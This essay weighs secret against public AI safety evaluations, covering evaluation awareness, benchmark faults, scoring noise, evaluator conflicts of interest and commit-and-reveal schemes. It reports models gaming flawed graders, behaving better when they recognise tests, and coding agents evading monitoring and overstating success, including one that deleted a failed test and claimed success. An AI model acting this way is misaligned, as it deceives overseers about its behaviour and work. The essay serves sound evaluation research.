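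The experiment took a couple of days and tested one added line. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but other observations in the same post are consistent with them. On a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, against about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring and a target that was hard to reach honestly, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaws. Its low rate on honeypots may therefore reflect how easily it recognises them, though one ordinary task isn't enough to establish this.

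Fable 5.2's cheating was also hard to spot. In some runs, the numbers it claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the automatic grader's correct warnings for errors. Kovařík and colleagues argue more generally that a test can be no better than the evaluator's ability to notice harm. A model that can choose misbehaviour the grader will miss can pass without recognising the test.

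Anthropic used a different measure of awareness in its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examined each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards.

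cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company's report is unclear about how common awareness was and gives almost no indication of whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection about the effect is the more serious one. Suppose that 1,000 audits turn up 10 failures, all of them in the 570 transcripts where awareness had no influence:

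- If awareness changed only harmless choices in the other 430, the failure rate is the 1% that the audit shows.
- If those 430 would otherwise have failed as often as the rest, the real rate is about 1.75%.
- If awareness prevented a failure in every one of them, the real rate is 44%.

The 43% figure is compatible with all of these. An institute needs to know how often a model fails when it is unaware of being tested, and counting transcripts more carefully can't establish that.

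*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a report from Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

### Drawing tests from real use

If invented scenarios give a test away, an evaluator can avoid many of the giveaways by using real conversations instead. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes OpenAI's method for doing this, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with a recent model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening of each conversation unchanged and has the new model continue from there. The company can then estimate, before anyone uses the new model, how often it will misbehave.

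Sampling from real use also means that the institute needs to hide only the particular conversations, to protect the test and the people who wrote them. It can announce that its test is a random sample of last month's conversations, because knowing this doesn't help a model tell which conversations are tests. A developer could prepare by training its model to behave well across the whole range of ordinary use, which is what the institute wants anyway.

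The copies are imperfect because each conversation contains replies from an older model, and the new one may notice that it wouldn't have written them. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but the identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested.

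Agents are harder to test this way, because the evaluator has to reproduce the files, websites and other tools an agent would use. OpenAI says a useful test should match the mix and length of real tasks. After finding dangerous behaviour in a long-running agent, the company built tests from the incidents. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests made the model safer in real use. But an evaluator can build such a test only after something has gone wrong.

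A random sample of ordinary use will also contain few dangerous situations. If a model does serious harm in one conversation out of 100,000, an evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Hardly any users ask for help with a biological weapon, and last month's data may not include any who did. The institute still has to write its own tests for hazards like these, though it can place them inside real conversations to make them less conspicuous.

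The main drawback of testing with real conversations is the risk to privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names may not conceal who they are, so developers usually can't share these conversations with outsiders. The institute that checks a developer's work therefore has to use less realistic test material than the developer has.

OpenAI has looked into whether outsiders can instead use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. These conversations lack the giveaways of an invented test, and they are a reasonable substitute for privacy purposes because they are already public. But that also means a model may have trained on them. The institute could ask volunteers for new conversations each month and keep them private, although volunteers may not use models the way other people do.

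Evaluators can also observe real use instead of running a test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for actual work, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of the research organisation Transluce. About 2% contained a severe case of the agent evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of it overstating success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. Since these were real jobs, the agents had no evaluation to recognise. The drawback is that the evidence arrives only after people have begun to rely on the agent.

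The developer can also narrow the gap between tests and real use by restricting real use to what it has tested. A coding assistant that accepts only short, self-contained tasks gives a misaligned model fewer signs that it is in deployment. But such limits make a product less useful, so developers are unlikely to restrict a general chatbot this much.

### Hiding the purpose

OpenAI's experiment suggests that an evaluator can't simply leave a test's purpose unstated. If an agent recognises a test but doesn't know what it measures, it may guess wrongly and do worse than it would in real use. If the evaluator states the true purpose, the agent knows which behaviour to display. The best option is a task with an obvious purpose, such as fixing a customer's website, so that the agent has no reason to look for another one.

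*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, awareness depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. An evaluator would therefore gain little by giving an invented company a longer history and more employees if the request is still one nobody would make. The study also found that awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking. But without those instructions, a model may just be less likely to mention that it has recognised a test.

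An institute can measure how much a test's stated purpose affects the results by randomizing it. It could run the same items with no stated purpose, the true purpose and a false one, and report all the results. A failure rate of 2% in every condition is more trustworthy than one that varies from 0% to 15% between conditions.

Models also learn about testing in general from published research. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that such knowledge may make models behave more safely even if they never mention a test. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that developers filter information about particular tests, training environments and oversight methods out of the data for potentially dangerous models. Cam supports the proposal mostly with conceptual arguments and is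 waiting for experiments.

Truong and colleagues want a test's design to be public so that people can judge it, but a model trained on a public design can learn what tests look like. Developers could partly resolve this conflict by filtering the design out of their training data. The institute would have to trust them to do this, and a model with internet access could still find the design during the test.

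### Training models to behave the same either way

If a model behaved identically in tests and in real use, its ability to recognise a test would do no harm. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema calls this property "evaluation invariance". In its document on how Claude should behave, Anthropic already asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences could be real.

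The instruction evidently doesn't guarantee the result, given how much one line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour in the honeypot. Measuring invariance also takes many runs when failures are rare. An institute could run the same items with and without a note that they are a test, but it would need about 2,300 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. A model that ignores the note might still respond to subtler clues, or treat both versions as tests.

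Training a model to behave consistently raises a similar difficulty. Developers can reward consistency only in episodes they observe, and a model that recognises those episodes may learn to be consistent only in them. Developers need some evidence from real use, such as Hsu and Arnesen's comparison or Zhang's, to tell whether the training worked.

Researchers can instead alter a model's internal activations during a test to suppress its awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Altering its activations made it behave in the test as it did with real users. The researchers knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave this way. With an ordinary model, they might suppress its guesses that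 it is in a test of ability but not its guesses that it is in a test of safety, a mistake that *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* warns against. An outside institute that can reach a model only through an API can't use this method.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest making real use look more like a test. A misaligned model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it would then rarely be sure enough to misbehave. In the earlier example, nine in ten tests carry a giveaway. If nine in ten real episodes carried it too, the model could not use it to tell tests from real use, and behaving well would again be its better strategy.

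The developer would have to add the giveaway to nearly all real use, since adding it to only half would leave 475 real episodes without it for every 5 such tests. If the model then treated ordinary users' requests as exercises, it might refuse more of them, or take less care because it thought nothing was at stake. OpenAI's agents did worse in tests than in real use, so a developer that made real use resemble those tests could make its agents less safe.

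## What secrecy costs: undetected errors, weaker comparisons and lost trust

The last premise of the case for secret testing is that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Researchers normally trust a result because other people can inspect the method and try it themselves. An evaluator that hides its questions loses some of that scrutiny, and drawing new questions for each model also makes scores harder to compare.

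### The case for publishing everything

If a test is public, anyone can check it for mistakes or run it again, and every model answers the same questions. Outsiders can see whether the questions favour a company that paid for them. A developer whose model fails can find out why, and citizens can judge whether their government is testing for the right things.

Some public tests also have little risk of contamination. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 of the questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Developers can't train on the answers because nobody knows them. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. All models get the same problems and a budget of $300 for each one. One of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%).

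Few safety tests can work this way, because the right response, such as refusing a harmful request, is usually known from the start. Even an Erdős problem loses its protection against gaming once someone publishes a solution. For most safety tests, an evaluator can't publish the whole test and also prevent gaming, so it has to ask how much it would lose by hiding the questions.

### Faulty questions

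Faults can remain in a test for a long time even when it is public. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair real software. Each item pairs a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects with a set of automatic checks that a repair has to pass. The model gets the report but not the checks. Before releasing the set in August 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept 500.

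OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the checks demanded one particular way of fixing the bug. One set looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentions, so a working repair that used another name failed.
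- In 18.8%, the checks covered things the report hadn't asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its checks tested the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The audit found faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined, not 59.4% of the whole benchmark, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that had never seen the official fixes could hardly score above 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

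The faults also gave contaminated models an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The checks for one task required a setting that the bug report didn't explicitly ask for, so a model relying on programming skill alone would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

Outsiders could not have found these faults in a hidden set. But OpenAI audited its own set, 18 months after releasing it, and could have done the same with hidden questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did so with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which it has published only twelve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12,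 together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The two parts of the set had been complete since February and June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the errors remained for about as long as those in SWE-bench Verified.

Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar after the corrections, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Stable rankings are little help to a safety evaluator who compares a score with a threshold. If 16 out of 100 hacking exercises reject correct solutions, a model that can solve 60% of sound exercises will score about 50%, and an institute with a 55% threshold for concern would let it through.

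When someone reports an error in a public question, others can check the report. Anyone can look up the problem with the function name and see that OpenAI is right. That check is useful because OpenAI may have had a reason to want the benchmark gone. The Decoder points out that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. With FrontierMath, outsiders have to rely on Epoch AI's account of nearly all of the 147 errors.

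An institute with a hidden set can copy OpenAI's method and review the items that strong models keep failing. This reveals checks that reject good answers, but not checks that accept bad ones. Accepting bad answers is more dangerous in a test of safeguards, for instance if a grader overlooks a harmful answer because it begins with an apology. The institute should also review a random sample that includes items the models passed. If 16% of the items are faulty and reviewers notice half of the faults they see, a random sample of 30 items has a 92% chance of revealing at least one fault.

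OpenAI itself concluded that the field needs more privately written tests. It recommends a public set, SWE-bench Pro, only until new ones are ready.

### Different questions for different models

Random draws add luck to every comparison. Take two models that would each pass 90% of the items in a very large pool, and give each its own random draw of 200. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

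√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. About one time in 20, luck alone will put these equally good models six points or more apart. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,800 items per model.

This matters most near a pass mark. If the mark is 88%, each of the two models has about a one-in-seven chance of failing. In about a quarter of cases, one will pass and the other will fail.

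The institute can reduce the noise by giving both models the same 200 items, because an item that is hard for one model is often hard for another. For two equally good models, the standard error is then √(s/n), where n is the number of items and s is the fraction that only one model passes. If each model shares half its failures with the other, s is 10% and the standard error is 2.2 points. If each shares four-fifths, s is 4% and the standard error is 1.4 points.

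An institute can use one hidden draw of test items for all the models it tests in the same month. But a developer that logs the items in January can train its next model on them before June. The institute then needs new items for the June tests and some way to compare those scores with January's.

Exam boards have the same problem every year and address it with score equating, which estimates how much harder one version of an exam is than another and adjusts the scores for the difference. A common method is to put some of the same questions, called anchors, in both versions. If this year's pupils do as well as last year's on the anchors but worse on the rest, the board infers that the new questions are harder.

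Leaked anchors can inflate an AI model's test result twice. A model that has trained on them will get them all right but do no better than before on the new items. This makes the new items look unusually hard, so the institute raises the model's score on those as well.

Older open-weight models are a safer way to compare the difficulty of different draws, since the institute can run them on its own machines without exposing any items. If several of them average 62% on January's draw and 57% on June's, June's items are about five points harder for models of that strength. The institute can adjust other models' scores for this difference, but only roughly. A five-point difference for weak models may be one point for a model that solves nearly everything, and questions that are hard for an old model may be easy for a new one.

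Another evaluator checking a result can repeat the test on the same items or replicate it on new items from the same distribution. Repeating it shows whether the first evaluator ran and scored the test correctly, but not whether the items were sound. Anyone who repeated SWE-bench Verified would have seen the same correct repairs fail the same checks. Replication is a better way to find out whether a result holds beyond the original items.

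If an institute hides only which items it drew, others can't repeat the test until it retires those items, but they can replicate it by writing new items that fit the published description of the distribution. If the institute hides the distribution too, outsiders can't repeat or replicate the test. They also can't interpret its margins of error, which apply only to similar questions, because they can't tell which questions count as similar.

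Truong and colleagues warn that as private tests become more common, a model may rank high on one and low on another. If the designs of both tests are public, readers can at least see whether the tests measure different skills.

### Who pays the evaluator

Secrecy makes it easier for an evaluator to favour a customer. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, show that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on SEAL, its private leaderboard. A company in this position could choose questions that suit its customers. It could also favour them unintentionally if the same people write a customer's training examples and later judge that customer's model.

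Bansal and Maini simulated the unintentional kind of bias, using language models in place of the human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new questions, and GPT-4o and Claude separately judged which copy had answered each question better.

| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
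|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude | 314 | 489 |

Bansal and Maini conclude that each judge was biased towards the copy it had taught, GPT-4o by 12.9% and Claude by 10.5%. However, both percentages come from the same gap of 93 verdicts between the two judges, and GPT-4o's own verdicts were almost evenly split. Claude may have favoured the copy it had taught, or that copy may have been better and GPT-4o may have given it too little credit. The choice of judge moved each copy's rating by 44 points on the kind of scale that Chatbot Arena uses, but the experiment can't show which judge was biased. Bansal and Maini saw no such effect in SEAL's actual rankings.

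Publishing the questions would let others repeat the comparison with different judges, but it wouldn't change a judge's preferences. Evaluators can also address the problem without revealing any questions. Bansal and Maini want evaluators to disclose their financial ties to developers and to separate the people who help train models from the people who test them, as financial firms separate divisions with conflicting interests.

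Epoch AI was late to declare OpenAI's role in its FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owned them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. The benchmark launched in November 2024, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement and didn't get it until later, shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI didn't at first disclose who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known these details. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the material, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

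The test was hidden from nearly everyone except OpenAI, one of the developers it was supposed to measure. This gave OpenAI an opportunity its rivals lacked, whether or not OpenAI took it. Readers of the scores couldn't allow for the arrangement because they didn't know about it. Epoch AI could have avoided much of the distrust by publishing the contract's terms at the start, and it has since promised to do so in future.

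The 50 withheld solutions allow only a rough check on OpenAI's models. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Standards that nobody can inspect

A developer that fails a secret test may not know whether to repair its model or dispute the result. In the safeguard test described earlier, an institute sends 300 harmful requests and raises an alarm after two or more failures. If its automatic grader marks 1% of proper refusals as harmful answers, even a perfect safeguard will fail the test 80% of the time. The developer could spot the mistake quickly if it saw those refusals. If it sees only the verdict, it may train the model to refuse more, which makes the model less useful without fixing the grader.

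The institute can let the developer inspect the items its model failed and then retire those items. In this example, that would use up about three of the 300 items per test, which is a small loss for a chance to correct the verdict.

The public has even less information. The US government told a handful of companies on 4 August 2026 that it wouldn't publish its framework for testing advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the government is choosing which companies may release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, according to The Information.

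In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page framework itself, and another 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners may use a model before its release. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cites commercial confidentiality and the privilege that protects internal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

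A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Truong and colleagues recommend the same division between content and design for AI tests in general.

Keeping the government's AI review framework secret does little to prevent gaming, because the large developers have already reviewed it. The secrecy mainly affects companies that haven't. Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026) and Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026) both report concerns that it gives the biggest companies a head start. It could also weaken the testing. Semafor reports industry worries that companies without a briefing won't volunteer because they don't know enough about the scheme, and the government can't find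 dangerous abilities in models that nobody submits. Even a company that has seen the framework may be unsure whether it applies, because it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities but doesn't clearly define the term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The government may still have good reasons to hide parts of the document. If it published a precise threshold for hacking ability, a developer would know how capable its model could become without receiving the designation. That is a reason to black out the threshold, but it is hard to see how it could justify blacking out every sentence on seven pages.

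Administration officials also told CAISI, the government's main testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while they put the executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. The pause takes away information the public used to have, even though publishing one score per model reveals very little about the test questions.

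American schools went through a similar dispute a generation ago. *An Examination in Secrecy* (Boser, 2001) describes how the public began to demand to see the questions as states attached more serious consequences to their exams. In Arizona, 90% of pupils failed a new graduation exam the first time the state gave it. A newspaper sued to see the questions and won in the first court, but the state appealed. In Ohio, a father won a similar case he brought in 1997. California's governor scrapped a one-year-old exam in 1995, partly because of its secrecy.

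By 2001, six states were publishing every exam after pupils had taken it. Others said they couldn't afford to. Arizona's schools superintendent estimated that publication would raise the annual cost of testing from about $1 million to about $8 million. But Massachusetts, which released almost all its questions, put the cost of doing so at 10% to 15% of a $5 million programme, or at most $750,000. It kept costs down by trying out new, unscored questions in every exam, so that replacements were always ready.

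An AI institute could also publish its questions after use, but it shouldn't copy the trial method exactly, because that would send next year's questions to the developers' servers. It can try them out on open-weight models instead. It should also expect developers to study the old questions closely. In Texas, which published its exams, teachers reported telling children to choose the answer with a division in it if a mathematics question contained the words "if" and "times". A language model can learn thousands of such shortcuts. Boser quotes Stephen Klein of the research organisation RAND, who expected the argument to fade once exam boards had so many questions that memorising the answers wouldn't help. But a child who had learned the Texas trick could still use it on new questions.

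### Questions that are dangerous in themselves

Some test items should stay secret even if no developer would train on them, because publishing them would help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

The reason for secrecy determines how long it has to last, as well as who must not see the item.

| Why the item is secret | Who should not see it | When the institute can publish it |
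|---|---|---|
| A developer could train on it | Developers, and anyone who might pass it on to them | After its last use |
| It explains how to cause serious harm | Anyone without a vetted need to know | Perhaps never |
| It gets around a model's safeguards | Anyone who might misuse the model | Once developers have fixed the weakness in all affected models |

Publishing the questions after the exam, as schools do, doesn't work for a weapons test. ISED recommends that evaluators instead describe how they created and checked the dataset, and perhaps add harmless made-up examples. That lets outsiders judge the design, but not whether a particular answer is right. Only a few vetted specialists can check an answer key about pathogens, so errors may last longer than they did in FrontierMath, even though a government may act on the score.

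An evaluator can limit the damage by deciding for each item whether to keep it secret. If a set of safety tests includes questions about pathogens and tasks that check whether a coding agent lies about finishing its work, only the pathogen questions need to stay secret permanently. The evaluator can publish the coding tasks as soon as it stops using them.

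## Keeping the questions hidden and the evaluation checkable

An evaluator can keep its questions secret and still let outsiders check parts of its work. Outsiders may want to know whether the questions are sound, whether the evaluator used the ones it prepared, or whether it tested the same model the public gets. No single arrangement lets them check all three, so an evaluator may have to combine several.

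### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues want evaluators to hide a test's content but publish its design, as the College Board does with the SAT. Outside specialists monitor how the SAT's secret questions perform and whether they are fair to different groups, and published studies compare students' scores with their later college grades.

These studies are a strong check on a hidden test, because nobody has to see a question to find out whether high scorers do well later. An AI institute could run similar studies for common faults. For example, it could check whether the coding agents that did worst on its hidden test also overstated their success most often in real sessions like those Zhang examined. It couldn't check a weapons test this way, since there should be no attacks to compare with the scores. It would also have far less data than the College Board, because it may test only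 a few dozen models a year.

Truong and colleagues also cite NIST's testing of face recognition as a precedent. Companies send their software to NIST, which runs all of it on the same hidden photographs. NIST publishes its protocols and each product's error rates, for mistaking two people for one and for failing to match two pictures of the same person. It often keeps the photographs secret even after a test ends, so buyers have to trust that they were suitable. Truong and colleagues think NIST has earned this trust partly because it has no product to sell.

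NIST can keep its photographs secret because the companies hand over their software, which developers of leading language models rarely do. NIST's AITE programme, described earlier, works the same way and is starting with three image-analysis tasks.

Publishing a test's design can help readers interpret its scores even if they never see the questions. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, and models judged whether each one was grammatical. The test items are private, apart from a few examples that aren't in the live test. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1. Burkert and colleagues explain that the linguists kept the sentences that leading models found hardest, so a low score is compatible with good performance on ordinary ones. Without that explanation, a reader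 might conclude from the score that language models know hardly any grammar.

However, readers can't tell from a description of a test whether each question fits that description. Nobody could have found the 147 faulty problems in FrontierMath by reading about how the test was supposed to work.

### A practice set and an official set

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. Its first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same collection, each with 1,000 prompts per category. It has published a tenth of the practice set and gives the rest to developers who ask. It grades chatbots on the official set, which it keeps confidential, and holds further prompts in reserve.

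Developers can use the practice set to find faults in their models, and outsiders can use the published part to judge what the official prompts are like. The random division also allows the ideal check for contamination that Recht and colleagues described. If a model gives unacceptable answers to 1.5% of 12,000 practice prompts and 2% of 12,000 official ones, the gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. In a single category, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the same gap would be less than one standard error.

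Like other comparisons of this kind, this one will not detect a developer that trains on similar prompts of its own, because the developer's model will improve on both sets.

MLCommons also hides part of the scoring. Several language models together judge whether an answer is acceptable. A developer that knew exactly how they did this could run the same judges on its model's answers and block any they rejected. The model would get a perfect score, but harmful answers that the judges overlook would still reach users.

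The drawback is that outsiders can't measure the judges' errors. MLCommons designed the system to miss as few harmful answers as possible and accepted more false alarms. To earn the top grade, a model may give unacceptable answers to at most 0.1% of the prompts. If the judges wrongly reject two good answers in a thousand, even a perfectly safe model will normally miss that grade, and its developer will have trouble finding out why.

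MLCommons (2026) expects the benchmark to become less informative over time. It plans to replace prompts when measurements show they no longer distinguish between models, and to record who wrote each prompt, when, how and why. But a prompt that every current model refuses may still be worth keeping, because a future model with a neglected safeguard might answer it.

MLCommons also makes agreements with AI companies so it can send them thousands of harmful prompts without setting off their abuse detection. A company that knows which account belongs to the tester could store its prompts, or have its model answer them more cautiously than it answers other users' prompts. The official set is therefore hidden from the public, but not reliably from the companies whose models MLCommons has tested.

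### Publishing the questions after use

Some people oppose any secrecy and would rather manage contamination by constantly adding questions. An evaluator that can produce questions quickly enough can partly satisfy them by using each question once and then publishing it. Liang and colleagues do this with ArxivRoll, a test they build from recent preprints, and mark each published set as expired. Outsiders can then check every question and repeat the test on any model they can still access.

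These checks come too late for some decisions. If a government approves a model because of its score, people may already be using the model by the time someone finds a fault in the questions. Developers can also study the old questions for patterns, as teachers in Texas did.

A new question may also have an answer that is already public. The correct answer to one of ArxivRoll's sentence-ordering questions is the order in the original paper, so a model trained on the paper was trained on the answer too, even if nobody has seen the question. Using recent papers reduces this risk, but a developer that collects new preprints every week could still have them before the test.

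ArxivRoll can replace its questions twice a year because a program writes them. Doing the same would be much more expensive for an institute that pays experts to write hacking exercises.

### A public generator with a secret seed

A program that writes test questions makes its random choices from a starting number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same questions. An institute could publish the whole program but keep the seed secret until after the test. Outsiders could inspect the program in advance, then use the seed to regenerate the exact questions.

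The seed has to be hard to guess. If it is a number between one and a million, a developer can run the program a million times and get every possible test.

Liang and colleagues generated one ArxivRoll set 32 times from the same papers, using a different seed each time. One model's accuracy ranged over about 2.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation below one point. An honest evaluator therefore needn't worry much about an unlucky seed, but a dishonest one could try all 32 and pick one that raised or lowered the model's score by a point or so.

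A developer can also run a public generator with its own seeds and train on the output. Suppose a program creates simulated company networks and hides a password in one of 20 places, changing only the names and the password each time. A model trained on a million of these networks will learn to look in those 20 places. It will find every password in the test, whatever the seed, but may fail to find one in a real network. The institute could detect this by leaving five of the hiding places out of the published program and comparing the model's results on those five with its results on the other 15.

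### Sealing the questions in advance

An evaluator with hidden questions could change them after seeing the results, for instance by dropping the ones that a favoured company's model failed. A method called commit-and-reveal lets outsiders detect this:

1. The institute puts the questions, answer keys and scoring rules in a file and adds a long random string.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
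3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later alter or backdate it.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can compute the fingerprint and check that it matches.

The random string prevents people from guessing the contents. Without it, a developer that knew the file contained only a seed between one and a million could compute the fingerprint of every possible seed in about a second and see which one matched.

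Making a separate fingerprint for each question also helps. If a developer disputes three failures, the institute can reveal just those three questions and prove that they were in the test from the start. It can keep a question about pathogens sealed permanently.

An evaluator could still choose a convenient seed before sealing it. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle a queue of proposed code changes, addresses a similar problem by ordering the changes with a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. An institute could seal a secret number, wait for the beacon's next number and combine the two to make the seed. It couldn't steer the result because it would seal its number before knowing the beacon's, and developers couldn't predict the test without knowing the institute's number. The institute could refuse to reveal its number if it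 disliked the outcome, but everyone would notice.

An evaluator could also seal several tests and reveal only the one with the result it wanted. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which assesses a program that tries to spot new research topics early, shows a simple defence. It published fingerprints of the program's bets before judging them. It lists the four bets sealed on 1 September 2026 together with a fifth sealed on 7 October, so readers would notice if one went missing.

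*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes using commit-and-reveal for benchmark scores, with the record kept on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that nobody can quietly alter it. In a pilot study, language models acting as judges changed some of their scores after the researchers revealed withheld information. Judges can't make such changes if they have to seal their scores before the information is revealed.

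A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the institute sealed it. If 16% of the questions were faulty then, they still are. The fingerprint also can't show who has read the file. Epoch AI could have sealed FrontierMath and later proved that every problem was unchanged, even though OpenAI had most of the solutions.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) acknowledges that even a proven score on a private benchmark is "information-free in a vacuum". It suggests adding zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about data without revealing the data. An institute could prove, for example, that its file contains 300 questions divided equally among 12 hazards. It couldn't prove this way that an answer about a pathogen is correct, because an expert has to read the answer to judge that. Under the scheme in *TRUCE* (2024), auditors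 read the questions and assess their quality, and the owner later proves that it used the same sealed set in the test. This scheme seems the best option for questions that an institute can never publish.

*Hashmarks* (2023) uses fingerprints to hide dangerous answers. Experts publish their questions with only the fingerprints of the answers. A developer can then check whether its model's answer is correct, but doesn't learn the correct answer if the model is wrong. The method uses a deliberately slow hash function to slow down guessing. If each guess takes a second, trying 100,000 possible words takes one computer about 28 hours, but trying the four options of a multiple-choice question takes four seconds. The answers must therefore be hard to guess. They must also have only one possible wording, because "300 degrees" and "300°" have different fingerprints. The method does little to prevent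 gaming, because a developer can research the published questions and train its model on the answers.

### How a double-blind evaluation works

None of these methods stops a developer from reading questions that arrive on its servers. Double-blind evaluation is meant to prevent this without giving the evaluator the model's weights.

It relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer builds a unique secret number into each chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. A data-centre operator who physically inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

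Users also need to know which software is running in the enclave, since a program inside could copy their data out. In a process called attestation, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key derived from the chip's secret number. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Ideally, the software's source code is public and always builds to exactly the same file, so outsiders can build it themselves and check that the fingerprints match.

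This protects a user from the data-centre operator, but a double-blind evaluation has two users who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing how much they have. The millionaires can agree on a short program that takes both figures, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running this program before sending a figure.

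In an AI evaluation, the programs themselves may contain trade secrets, so the two sides can't simply show each other all their code. Trask and colleagues propose roughly this procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave, and both check the attestation. The party that started it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
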